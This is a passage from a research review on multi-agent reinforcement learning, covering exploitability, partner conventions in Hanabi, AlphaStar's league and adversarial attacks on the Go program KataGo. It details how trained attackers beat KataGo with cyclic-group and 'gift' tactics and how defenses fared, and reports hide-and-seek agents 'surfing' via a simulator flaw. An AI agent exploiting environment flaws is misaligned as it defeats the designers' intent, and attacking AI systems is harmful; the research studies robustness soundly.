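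One experiment by Sokota and colleagues does show how a program can become too specialized. The search normally has to stay close to the move network's choices. With this restriction, search raised the program's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218. Without it, search lowered the rating from 2095 to 1733. Sokota and colleagues explain that the simulated opponent always plays like the move network, so the unrestricted search took advantage of quirks that other opponents don't share. An agent that always plays paper because its usual opponent favors rock is too specialized in the same way.

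An agent can also have a fatal weakness despite a long winning record. For example, a program might play perfectly except that it resigns in one rare position, which ordinary opponents reach once in 10,000 games. It would have a 90% chance of playing 1,000 games without revealing the flaw, but an opponent who knew how to force that position would win every time. Researchers found exploitable weaknesses in the superhuman Go program KataGo by training opponents to attack it.

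In a symmetric game, a policy with an exploitability of at most 0.05 can't lose by more than 0.05 per game on average to any opponent, including those nobody has thought of.

### What exploitability can show about a goal

If an exploiter reliably beats a policy, we know the policy doesn't win against everyone, but not why it loses. An agent that always plays paper could be pursuing the best result against its old rock-heavy opponents, or it could have a fixed habit. An adaptive agent might be trying to beat everyone and accepting some risk to do so.

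The Street Fighter agents' training reward counted damage dealt three times as heavily as damage taken, with a bonus for winning or a penalty for losing. An agent that dealt 10 points of damage by taking 20 would gain 3 × 10 − 20 = 10 in reward before any bonus or penalty, even though the exchange left it closer to losing. An exploiter might therefore win because the agent blocks badly or because the agent competently pursues damage, and the win rate alone would not distinguish the two. Briefly retraining the agent against the exploiter, as in Shah and colleagues' test of capability, could help to tell them apart, especially alongside a record of which exchanges the agent accepts.

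Low exploitability is also ambiguous. In one version of three-by-three Hex with hidden moves, Rudolph and colleagues found a fixed set of instructions with which the first player always wins. For each situation, the instructions list cells to try in order, and the player tries the next one if the opponent occupies the first. To check the instructions, they calculated the average result against an opponent that moves at random. Such an opponent has some chance of playing any sequence of moves, so an average of exactly 1 means no sequence beats the instructions.

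This player's exploitability is zero, and the goal "win" correctly predicts its result against every opponent. But the player is only a table of moves, which doesn't represent winning or compare possible plans. A neural network with equally low exploitability might not do so either.

*Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that adjusts each player's policy directly against its worst-case opponent, and proves that exploitability approaches zero for one form of the method. Low exploitability is the training objective here, but a policy trained this way could still store good moves without representing that objective.

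### More players and shared interests

With three players, an equilibrium no longer protects a player when both of the others change strategy. Suppose each player picks A or B, and a player who picks differently from the other two pays each of them one point. If everyone chooses at random, nobody can gain by switching alone. But if two players switch to always picking A, the third, still choosing at random, is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of one point per round. Researchers can still measure how much each player would gain by switching alone, but a score of zero doesn't limit a player's losses when several others change at once.

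When players share interests, the worst-case opponent may not be worth worrying about. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to pass safely, and they will if both keep left or both keep right. Each convention is an equilibrium, but a driver who has learned to keep left will crash into one who has learned to keep right, even though neither is exploiting the other.

Sokota and colleagues also adapted Ataraxos to Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25, and reported an average of 24.65 for teams of two. Both players were copies of the same program, so the score doesn't show how well it would play with a partner that had learned different conventions.

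## Do agents learn to win, or to beat the opponents they trained with?

An exploiter shows how badly a policy can lose to an opponent trained to attack it. A milder test pairs the agent with one it didn't train with, but which learned the same game in the same way. If the agent learned to do well against anyone, replacing its training partner with an equally skilled agent should make little difference.

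### Swapping partners between training runs

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) ran this test in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They used independent learning to train two agents side by side. They repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run. If D is the average total score of pairs that trained together and O is the average for pairs from different runs, the proportional loss is

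R = (D − O) / D

They call the effect that R measures joint-policy correlation.

The main example was laser tag on a grid, where each agent sees only part of the map and scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam of light. On the smallest map, pairs that trained together scored 30.44 points and pairs from different training runs scored 20.03, or 34% fewer. The gap was a little over 60% on a larger map and 72% on the largest, where the scores were 20.15 and 5.71.

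Training together doesn't always have this effect. The loss was 0.3% in a game about collecting apples and 2.2% in one about reaching a destination. Lanctot and colleagues presume the losses were small because neither game requires the agents to coordinate.

R is useful in laser tag because a player who is hit loses no points, so a pair's total can rise or fall. In a zero-sum game, every pair's total is zero whatever the agents have learned, so researchers have to look instead at win rates against opponents from outside the training run.

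### Hanabi and its private codes

The losses can be much larger in cooperative games. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and try to play the cards in the right order. They can give hints from a limited supply, each pointing out a partner's cards of one color or rank. This limit makes it useful to give hints extra meanings that both players understand. Such a shared understanding is a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), following the philosopher David Lewis, describes a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with several possible solutions.

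In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 Hanabi agents with each of several methods, using four network designs and three random seeds. Agents trained by a self-play method called SAD averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when playing with one another, which researchers call cross-play. In one pair, an agent hinted at a particular color to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

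The gap was narrower when the SAD agents also had to predict whether each of their cards was playable, and their cross-play average rose to 17.65. Hu and colleagues suggest that this task encourages agents to rely on what a hint literally reveals.

"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination proposes a remedy, other-play, that changes the training partner. The paper explains it with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1 point when paired with a copy of itself. Separate training runs can settle on different levers, so two strangers match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points.

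In other-play, the agent trains with a copy of itself that sees a randomly relabeled version of the game. Here, that means shuffling the nine equal levers, so only the 0.9 lever reliably produces a match. If φ is a relabeling that leaves the game itself unchanged, the two objectives are

self-play: maximize J(π, π)

other-play: maximize the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all φ

In Hanabi, the relabelings are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colors. Other-play raised SAD's cross-play average from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when combined with the prediction task. The agents' self-play scores hardly changed. Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each type of agent, averaging 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

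Other-play doesn't remove every private convention, because some survive the shuffling of colors. For example, some agents used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card". In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that other-play agents averaged 23.98 points when playing with themselves, 17.36 with agents from other training runs and 12.18 with a program trained to imitate people.

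### Choosing opponents means choosing an objective

Competitive training offers a similar choice. Suppose a training algorithm has stored policies μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and gives each a weight σₖ. A new policy π that trains against this mixture learns to maximize

Σₖ σₖ J(π, μₖ)

The training method supplies the weights. Lanctot and colleagues show that several older methods are the same algorithm with different weights.

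| Training method | Mixture that the new policy learns to beat |
|---|---|
| Self-play against the latest copy | The current policy only |
| Iterated best response | The last finished policy only |
| Fictitious self-play | All earlier policies, weighted equally |
| Prioritized fictitious self-play | Earlier policies, weighted by how hard they are for the learner to beat |
| Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) | All stored policies, weighted by an equilibrium or another rule |

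Fictitious self-play adapts fictitious play to agents that learn by reinforcement. Its drawback is that a strong agent spends much of its time beating weak old opponents. Prioritized fictitious self-play, which DeepMind developed for AlphaStar, instead has agent A meet a stored opponent B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C])

where the sum covers every candidate opponent C. The usual choice is f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, where a larger p concentrates training on the hardest opponents. Suppose an agent beats three old opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With p = 2, it meets them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of its games. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as a smooth approximation to maximizing the agent's worst result, whereas fictitious self-play maximizes its average result. An alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favors evenly matched opponents and gives 18%, 50% and 32%.

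PSRO calculates its mixture of stored policies from a table of their results against each other, and recalculates it whenever it adds a policy. The mixture can be a Nash equilibrium, but Lanctot and colleagues warn that a policy trained only against equilibrium play may be unprepared for situations that never arise in such play. They therefore give every stored policy a minimum weight.

These choices can lead the learner to play different moves. Suppose the stored rock-paper-scissors policies are two copies of always-rock and one of always-paper, and the learner currently plays paper. Under fictitious self-play, paper earns 2/3 of a point on average, so the learner keeps playing it. Prioritized fictitious self-play drops the rock players, which the learner already beats every time, and trains it to play scissors. PSRO also trains it to play scissors if it uses a Nash equilibrium, because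 the equilibrium among the stored policies is always-paper.

In laser tag, training against a broader mixture of policies made agents much less dependent on their training partners. Lanctot and colleagues used a parallel version of PSRO with ten levels, in which each level trains against a mixture of policies up to its own level. The loss from swapping partners fell from 34% to 5.5% on the smallest map and from 72% to 15% on the largest. On the largest map, pairs from the same run scored slightly lower (18.72 instead of 20.15), but pairs from different runs scored much higher (15.90 instead of 5.71).

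They also compared methods on Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards. A version of fictitious self-play eventually produced policies that were harder to exploit, while PSRO and its parallel version won more from a set of fixed opponents. They attribute the higher winnings to PSRO's policies having trained to recognize and exploit flaws in a range of opponents.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar trained its agents against opponents chosen for several purposes. Its league had 12 agents: three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. All of them began as copies of networks trained to imitate human players.

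Main agents spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on prioritized fictitious self-play against every past player in the league. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and older main agents that the agent could no longer beat. When there were no such opponents, these games became self-play.

Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. If an exploiter was winning less than 20% of its games, it spent half its time playing older, often easier versions of those agents. Once it beat all three main agents more than 70% of the time, or ran out of time, the algorithm added a frozen copy to the league and reset the exploiter to its human-imitating starting point.

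League exploiters trained against all past players to find strategies that no player in the league could counter. Main exploiters didn't target the league exploiters' weaknesses, so training put less pressure on the league exploiters to become robust.

Vinyals and colleagues tested these choices in a simplified setting with one map and one of StarCraft's three races. The table shows each method's Elo rating against a fixed set of test agents, and its lowest win rate against any past version of itself, averaged over training.

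| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, prioritized | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current self, half prioritized | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play was almost as strong as the best method by Elo, but it typically lost more often than it won against at least one of its earlier versions. Training only against past players prevented much of this forgetting but led to far lower ratings. Combining the two kept the benefits of both. Someone looking only at Elo would have little reason to prefer the combination to plain self-play.

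Adding exploiters helped further. The main agents' Elo was 1,540 in a league of only main agents, 1,693 with main exploiters added, and 1,824 with league exploiters added as well. Vinyals and colleagues also compared whole leagues by having each play an equilibrium mixture of its members, which penalizes leagues that are easy to exploit. With the same additions, the score on this measure rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

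The exploiters remained specialists. If winning at least 70% of games counts as beating an opponent, the league contained about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 with only main agents. New main agents consistently beat old ones. The choice of opponents explains much of the difference between exploiters and main agents, although the resets also gave exploiters less time to develop.

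The main agents also succeeded against opponents outside the league. They improved against 17 held-out agents that followed particular strategies, such as attacking early with flying units. In anonymous online games, they ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. This is good evidence that they learned more than how to beat a list of stored opponents.

But AlphaStar had already learned from human play. In the simplified setting, an agent trained without human data reached an Elo of only 149, compared with 1,540 for one that started by imitating people and kept getting rewards and penalties based on human play. The held-out agents also used strategies taken from human games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the online games didn't measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar if they played it repeatedly. Its main agent later proved fragile against some uncommon counterstrategies.

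### Hide-and-seek

Shifting opponents can also lead agents to learn skills that nobody rewarded directly. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of simulated hiders and seekers in a world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders had a head start, during which the seekers couldn't move and neither team scored. After that, the hiders got +1 at each moment if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. Neither team was rewarded for using objects.

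At first, the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million games, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls. Within 10 million more, the hiders had learned to move the ramps far away and lock them there before building.

After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and "surf" on it to the shelter, though Baker and colleagues had expected the previous stage to be the last. Surfing worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along while standing on a box they were holding. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter.

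Each new strategy made sense as a reply to the other team's latest one. This sequence fits the goals "stay hidden" and "find the hiders", but it also fits "beat the current opponents". The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, because the researchers didn't report matches between teams from different training runs. Any goal would also have to depend on the agent's role, because all the agents shared one network, which hid or searched depending on its assigned team.

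Baker and colleagues instead tested whether skills learned in hide-and-seek helped with other tasks. They replaced the network's final layer, trained the network on five new tasks, and compared it with one that started from scratch and one that had first trained to explore. The hide-and-seek network did slightly better at returning to its starting point after locking a box, locking boxes in a hidden order, and moving boxes to marked positions. It did slightly worse than the exploring network at keeping track of boxes that had gone out of sight.

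The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. The hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters, yet their network learned this task slightly more slowly than one starting from scratch and reached the same final score. Baker and colleagues suspect that its skills were "entangled and difficult to fine-tune". That would fit a set of habits tied to hide-and-seek, but it isn't strong evidence against a more unified goal, because an agent could hide well from any seeker without quickly learning a task that rewards something else.

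### Newer tests with unfamiliar partners

Hanabi agents can learn compatible conventions without other-play. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) studies a bonus for random behavior and illustrates the idea with a game in which two partners each choose among three actions. Each partner earns 2 if both choose action 1 or both choose action 2, −2 if one chooses action 1 and the other action 2, and 1 if either chooses action 3. Self-play finds one of the outcomes worth 2, but agents from separate runs are as likely to clash as to match, so they average 0, less than the 1 that action 3 guarantees.

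Forkel and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, so agents from different runs play together as well as copies of one agent. After training, they make each agent take its most probable action, which removes the leftover randomness. With a bonus weight of 0.05, an ordinary policy-gradient method achieved nearly perfect cross-play between seeds in Hanabi, better than all the earlier specialized methods. Rudolph and colleagues found that bonuses of about this size also made policies in competitive games harder to exploit.

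But runs that agree with each other can still play badly. In Yokai, another cooperative game, a bonus large enough to make every run agree produced very poor policies.

Agents from different seeds may still be too alike to count as strangers. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained other-play agents for Yokai with 11 variants of the same program, changing details such as the network type and learning schedule. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from other variants, so these changes made no meaningful difference, at least for this method in this game.

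Agents face a harder test when their partners trained with different rewards. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver food together. Every agent's main reward was for deliveries, but the partners had trained with different bonuses for intermediate steps, such as picking up a dish. In one kitchen, an agent from an existing method designed for unfamiliar partners scored 20.6 with these partners. Ten such agents choosing actions by majority vote scored 67.4, and ten that had trained with different bonuses scored 131.4. Voting accounts for a large part of the improvement, but varying the training rewards nearly doubled the score.

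Agents can fail in this way without self-play training. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave language models written rules for small cooperative games. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob earns them both 10 points by naming it or loses 10 by getting it wrong. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, but they haven't agreed what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat, while GPT-5.2 produced an argument that a light naturally means a dog. Pairs of different models averaged well below 5 points.

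More capable models weren't reliably better. Two small models usually chose the safe option, while several larger ones didn't. When Hayler and colleagues added a written instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, the models consistently paid to reveal the animal. But the same instruction made them too cautious in games where they could have built a convention as they played. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) instead trains agents to use what their partner is attending to as a signal, so they can settle on a choice during play.

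In competitive games, agents still have weaknesses that ordinary opponents don't reveal, as Ding's Street Fighter exploiters showed. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, searched a football simulator for starting positions from which a leading program, TiZero, did worse than other policies. The search found varied positions of this kind, including one in which TiZero mishandled the offside rule.

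### What failure with a stranger implies

AlphaStar's online results are the strongest evidence here of a general ability to win, while the SAD agents' Hanabi scores are the clearest case of success that depends on playing with familiar partners. Neither set of results establishes what goals the agents pursue.

A Hanabi agent might be trying to score as high as possible with any partner but not know a new partner's conventions. Researchers could test this by letting it play many games with the same new partner while remembering the earlier ones. An agent pursuing a high score with anyone should stop using hints that its partner keeps misreading, if it can learn from the mistakes. An agent that keeps using them might have a goal tied to its old partners, or it might just be acting out of habit. Briefly retraining the agent with the new partner, as in Shah and colleagues' test of capability,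 would show whether it could easily have played better.

AlphaStar's wins against people fit a general goal of winning, but they also fit an objective that covers only the league's opponents, as long as people play enough like the league. Only games against opponents whose strategies the league lacked can distinguish the two explanations. AlphaStar's losses to uncommon strategies fit the narrower objective better, but they could also reflect a lack of skill.

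Even the goal "do well with strangers" is incomplete unless we specify which strangers. In the lever game, choosing the 0.9 lever earns 0.9 with an other-play agent but nothing with an ordinary self-play agent, which never chooses it. With a self-play agent, guessing among the other nine levers earns 0.11 on average, and an agent can't do better unless it knows something about which lever its partner will choose.

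## What did the defeats of superhuman Go programs show?

Researchers have trained opponents to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, and studied in detail how it loses to them.

### KataGo and its visits

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. Adjacent stones of one color form a group. A player captures an enemy group by filling its liberties, the empty points next to it.

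KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, learned Go through self-play. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses both to look ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits. On each visit, the program follows one line of possible moves and usually has the network evaluate one new position at the end of it. With a single visit per move, KataGo plays the move its network rates highest.

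In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022. They estimate that it played like a weak professional with one visit (search step) per move and better than any human with more than about 128. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

### Training an attacker

The attacker was a second network that played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but had no access to its weights. The attacker started from random weights, so at first it would have lost almost every game to the full program. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it against older KataGo networks first, then against stronger ones, and then increased KataGo's search.

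The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo without search would pass while the attacker still had stones scattered in KataGo's territory. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, those stones canceled the territory around them, so the attacker passed too and won. The attacker won 99.9% of games after using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

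Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against KataGo with this rule in place. The training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's, and the attacker found a different weakness. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo at one visit. At 4,096 visits it won 97.3% of 1,000 games, even with the passing rule switched off. It still won 82% of 50 games at 1 million visits and 72% of 50 at 10 million.

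The attacker wins by capturing a cyclic group, which is a group of stones that forms a closed ring. In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, the attacker opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the attacker started a small group that looked dead by normal standards. KataGo built around it, and its stones eventually joined into a ring. From move 74, the attacker slowly enclosed the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that someone with only a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere, lost the whole ring and could not recover. In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture.

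The attacker is otherwise a poor player. A novice on the research team beat it, and when the team let the public play it online, it settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank, after more than 2,300 games. Judged only by its games against KataGo, it would rate about 620 Elo points higher than KataGo. The results form a cycle: the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. In Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top account, cycles become rarer among the strongest players, but that offers little protection against an opponent this weak. If the players alternate colors, the result at 4,096 visits puts KataGo's exploitability at 0.95 or more, where 1 is the maximum.

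### Other programs and human attackers

The attacker had trained only against KataGo, and its search predicted KataGo's replies even when it played other opponents. It still won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs.

People can carry out the attack more reliably. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo version that was the strongest program available on a popular Go server. Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and beat the server's program after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

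In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, with a head start of two stones in each game. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that KataGo had 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours in total, and that Shin won the last game by avoiding fights and holding on to territory. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the head start at about 17 points. The match shows roughly how much help the best human needs to beat KataGo by playing good Go. Pelrine needed no head start, although the program he beat was several years older and had no defense against cyclic attacks.

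There is less evidence from other games. Wang and colleagues note that earlier attackers of this kind had beaten simulated robots, but those robots were not superhuman. They acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

### Adding cyclic positions to the training

The attack is easy to explain to a beginner. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses against it.

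KataGo's developers had already begun the simplest one. From December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions taken from cyclic attacks, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. Wu spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits.

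But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It also became more specialized, with its win rate against the old, undefended KataGo falling from 97% to 56%.

Tseng and colleagues repeated this with later networks. Against the December 2023 network, one attacker won with a new cyclic shape, and another discovered what the researchers call the gift attack. In this attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one stone back but can't, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This brings one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. KataGo made the mistake even though one of its network's inputs marks the moves this rule forbids.

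KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training. By May 2024, the new cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which builds a larger, longer ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. They didn't test the larger networks that the developers began releasing that month.

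### Nine rounds of attack and defense

The second defense trained KataGo against the attackers. In each of nine rounds, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. A new attacker then trained against the improved defender. The attackers had much the same role as the exploiters in AlphaStar's league.

With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones, though it rarely won every game. The last attacker won 42% of games against the last defender at 65,536 visits. All nine attackers used rings but varied the ring's size, its position and the shape of the stones inside it, differences that hardly matter to a human defender.

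Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds. The attacker used less than 5% as much computation as the defender and won 81% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits. It won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096 visits, so the defense made KataGo harder to beat when KataGo searched more. But the defense made KataGo about 107 Elo points weaker in ordinary play.

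The nine attackers in this experiment used about 18 times as much computation as the nine defenders. A way of finding attacks with less computation might therefore make it possible to train against enough of them for the defense to work. Tseng and colleagues propose this as a next step.

### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs known to be vulnerable probably all use convolutional networks, in which each layer mainly combines information from nearby points on the board. If this local processing caused the vulnerability, a vision transformer might avoid it, because each of its layers can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch through self-play, and at 65,536 visits it won two of three games against professionals.

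Wang and colleagues' original attacker had never played against a transformer, but it beat this one in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer and found it the easiest of the defended programs to attack. The transformer became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of recovering as it grew stronger.

The table gives the attackers' win rates against each defended program. The last column compares the computation used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, with that used to train the defender.

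| Defense | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth attacker | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
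| Vision transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's result shows that a Go program can have the weakness without using convolution. It doesn't show that the transformer could be beaten with little computation, because the attacker had used far more computation than the transformer had.

### Does KataGo aim to win and misjudge some positions?

On this reading, KataGo tries to win against anyone but falsely believes that rings of stones are safe. That would explain its play during an attack, since it would be reasonable to ignore the ring and take points elsewhere if the ring were safe.

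KataGo often saves the ring once its search uncovers the danger. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. When they gave it 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of the ten.

However, more search helps only partly. Attackers that trained against deeper search learned to set their traps further ahead. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture and the capture itself rose from 6.4 to 8.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move at 1 billion.

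It is also unclear how much the search reveals about what KataGo learned. Programmers wrote the search to prefer moves that lead to high estimated chances of winning, so the complete program would pursue winning to some extent whatever the network had learned. With very little search, the defenders in the nine-round experiment often lost even to attackers they had trained against.

### Did KataGo learn only to beat players like itself?

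Rings of this kind are rare in normal play, and nothing in self-play specifically encourages a program to build them. KataGo's search also predicts its opponent's moves with KataGo's own network, so in a sense it always plans against itself. Self-play would explain why programs with different networks share the weakness, since they all learned that way. Tseng and colleagues consider it a likely cause, because always facing an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration. Researchers could test this by attacking an equally strong program trained with PSRO or DeepNash's method.

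But even if self-play caused the weakness, KataGo's goal may still be broader than beating copies of itself. It beats human professionals without having trained against them. Strange play alone isn't enough to beat it. Wang and colleagues wrote simple programs that played at random, filled in the edges of the board, moved in a spiral or mirrored KataGo's moves. None did well against the mid-2022 network once it had at least four search visits per move.

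An experiment could test whether KataGo loses because it mispredicts its opponent or because it misjudges the position. Researchers could let KataGo's search use the attacker's real policy to predict the attacker's replies, while leaving the network's estimates of who is winning unchanged. If KataGo then saved its rings, the losses would come from its assumption that the opponent plays like itself. If it still treated doomed rings as safe, they would come from how it judges positions.

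A simpler test already points toward the judgment of positions. Tseng and colleagues built a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black is winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White dropped to 1.7%. The transformer was making the same assumptions about its opponent in both cases. (At 2,048 visits, it judged the intact ring correctly too, giving White 6.5%.)

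### Does KataGo rely on rules of thumb about groups?

The remaining possibility is that the network has learned heuristics for judging whether groups are safe, and that these fail for unfamiliar shapes. Wu suggests that as information passes around a ring from one part of the network to the next, the network may not detect that the information has returned to its starting point. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe.

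Wang and colleagues looked for traces of this inside the network by comparing nearly identical positions with and without a complete ring. At layer 26, a few of the 256 channels, each of which holds one value for every point on the board, responded very differently to the two positions. The same channels had changed in a later network trained on cyclic positions. Wang and colleagues caution that these channels may reflect the problem without causing it. The network receives each group's liberty count as an input, so if Wu is right, it must be overriding correct input.

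Heuristics would explain why the defenses had to deal with one shape after another. A program that had learned how rings work in general would not need new training each time the stones inside them changed. An early KataGo network also seemed to rely on habit. It resisted one version of the attacker better than later, stronger networks did, but the team's Go expert suspected that it was no better at recognizing the danger. When it was far ahead, it tended to make unnecessary captures, and these happened to save its groups.

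By Shah and colleagues' test of capability, KataGo was already capable of beating the original attacker. In the first of the nine rounds, the defender's win rate at 300 visits leveled off after 14 GPU-days of computation, compared with about 21,700 for KataGo's original training. Yet after all nine rounds it still couldn't reliably beat new attackers. Whether KataGo lacked the skill therefore depends on whether the task is to beat one attacker or to handle rings in general.

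KataGo could also be aiming to win while relying on faulty heuristics to judge its groups. Whether it has that aim depends on whether it chooses moves using a general judgment of who is winning or separate habits for different shapes. Researchers could try to correct the network's judgment of rings directly, for instance by adjusting the channels at layer 26, and then have it play without search or further training. If it immediately began to save rings of every shape, including ones that no defender had encountered, that would be evidence that it has a general aim of winning and one mistaken judgment. If each shape needed its own correction, or if the network judged the ring correctly but still played elsewhere, a collection of habits would describe it better.

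## Can population-based training give agents rewards of their own?

Researchers have to infer what KataGo might be aiming at from its play and its network. Some other agents each have their own reward function, which changes while a population of agents trains. Researchers can read the function's values directly, which gives them an extra clue.

### Learning, comparing, copying and mutating

Designers often can't train a network directly on what they care about. They may want accuracy on new data, for example, but can only adjust the weights to reduce errors on old data. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* therefore uses two objectives. Each network learns from a substitute objective, and the method copies the networks that score better on the true one.

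Each network in the population has its own weights θ and settings h, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. After a network takes many learning steps on the substitute objective, the algorithm measures its performance on the true one. The algorithm then replaces the weights and settings of weak networks with those of stronger ones and randomly changes the copied settings. Training continues from the copied weights, so the settings can change during a single run.

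In a toy example, the true objective is 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), but the learners can only follow the gradient of 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²). Two learners start at θ = (0.9, 0.9), one with h = (1, 0) and the other with h = (0, 1). Each shrinks one coordinate to zero and leaves the other at 0.9, for a true score of 0.39. If one learner copies the other's weights and then shrinks the remaining coordinate, its score can approach 1.2.

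The settings in this example determine what each learner maximizes, so the same procedure can adjust an agent's reward, with winning as the true objective. It can also spread settings that contributed little to an agent's success. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) describes replacing unlucky agents with luckier ones as a strength, but a lucky agent's reward function spreads along with its policy.

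### Capture the Flag

In Capture the Flag, each team tries to take the flag from the other's base and carry it home. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag they are carrying and is sent back to their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag in teams of two on randomly generated maps. Each agent saw only the pixels on its screen and made 4,500 decisions per game. An agent trained through self-play with a reward only for the final result learned nothing, because one result gives little information about which of thousands of actions helped.

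The researchers therefore gave each agent an internal reward for events during the game, and let the population adjust it. The two objectives were

learning: maximize the average of Σₜ γᵗ w(ρₜ)

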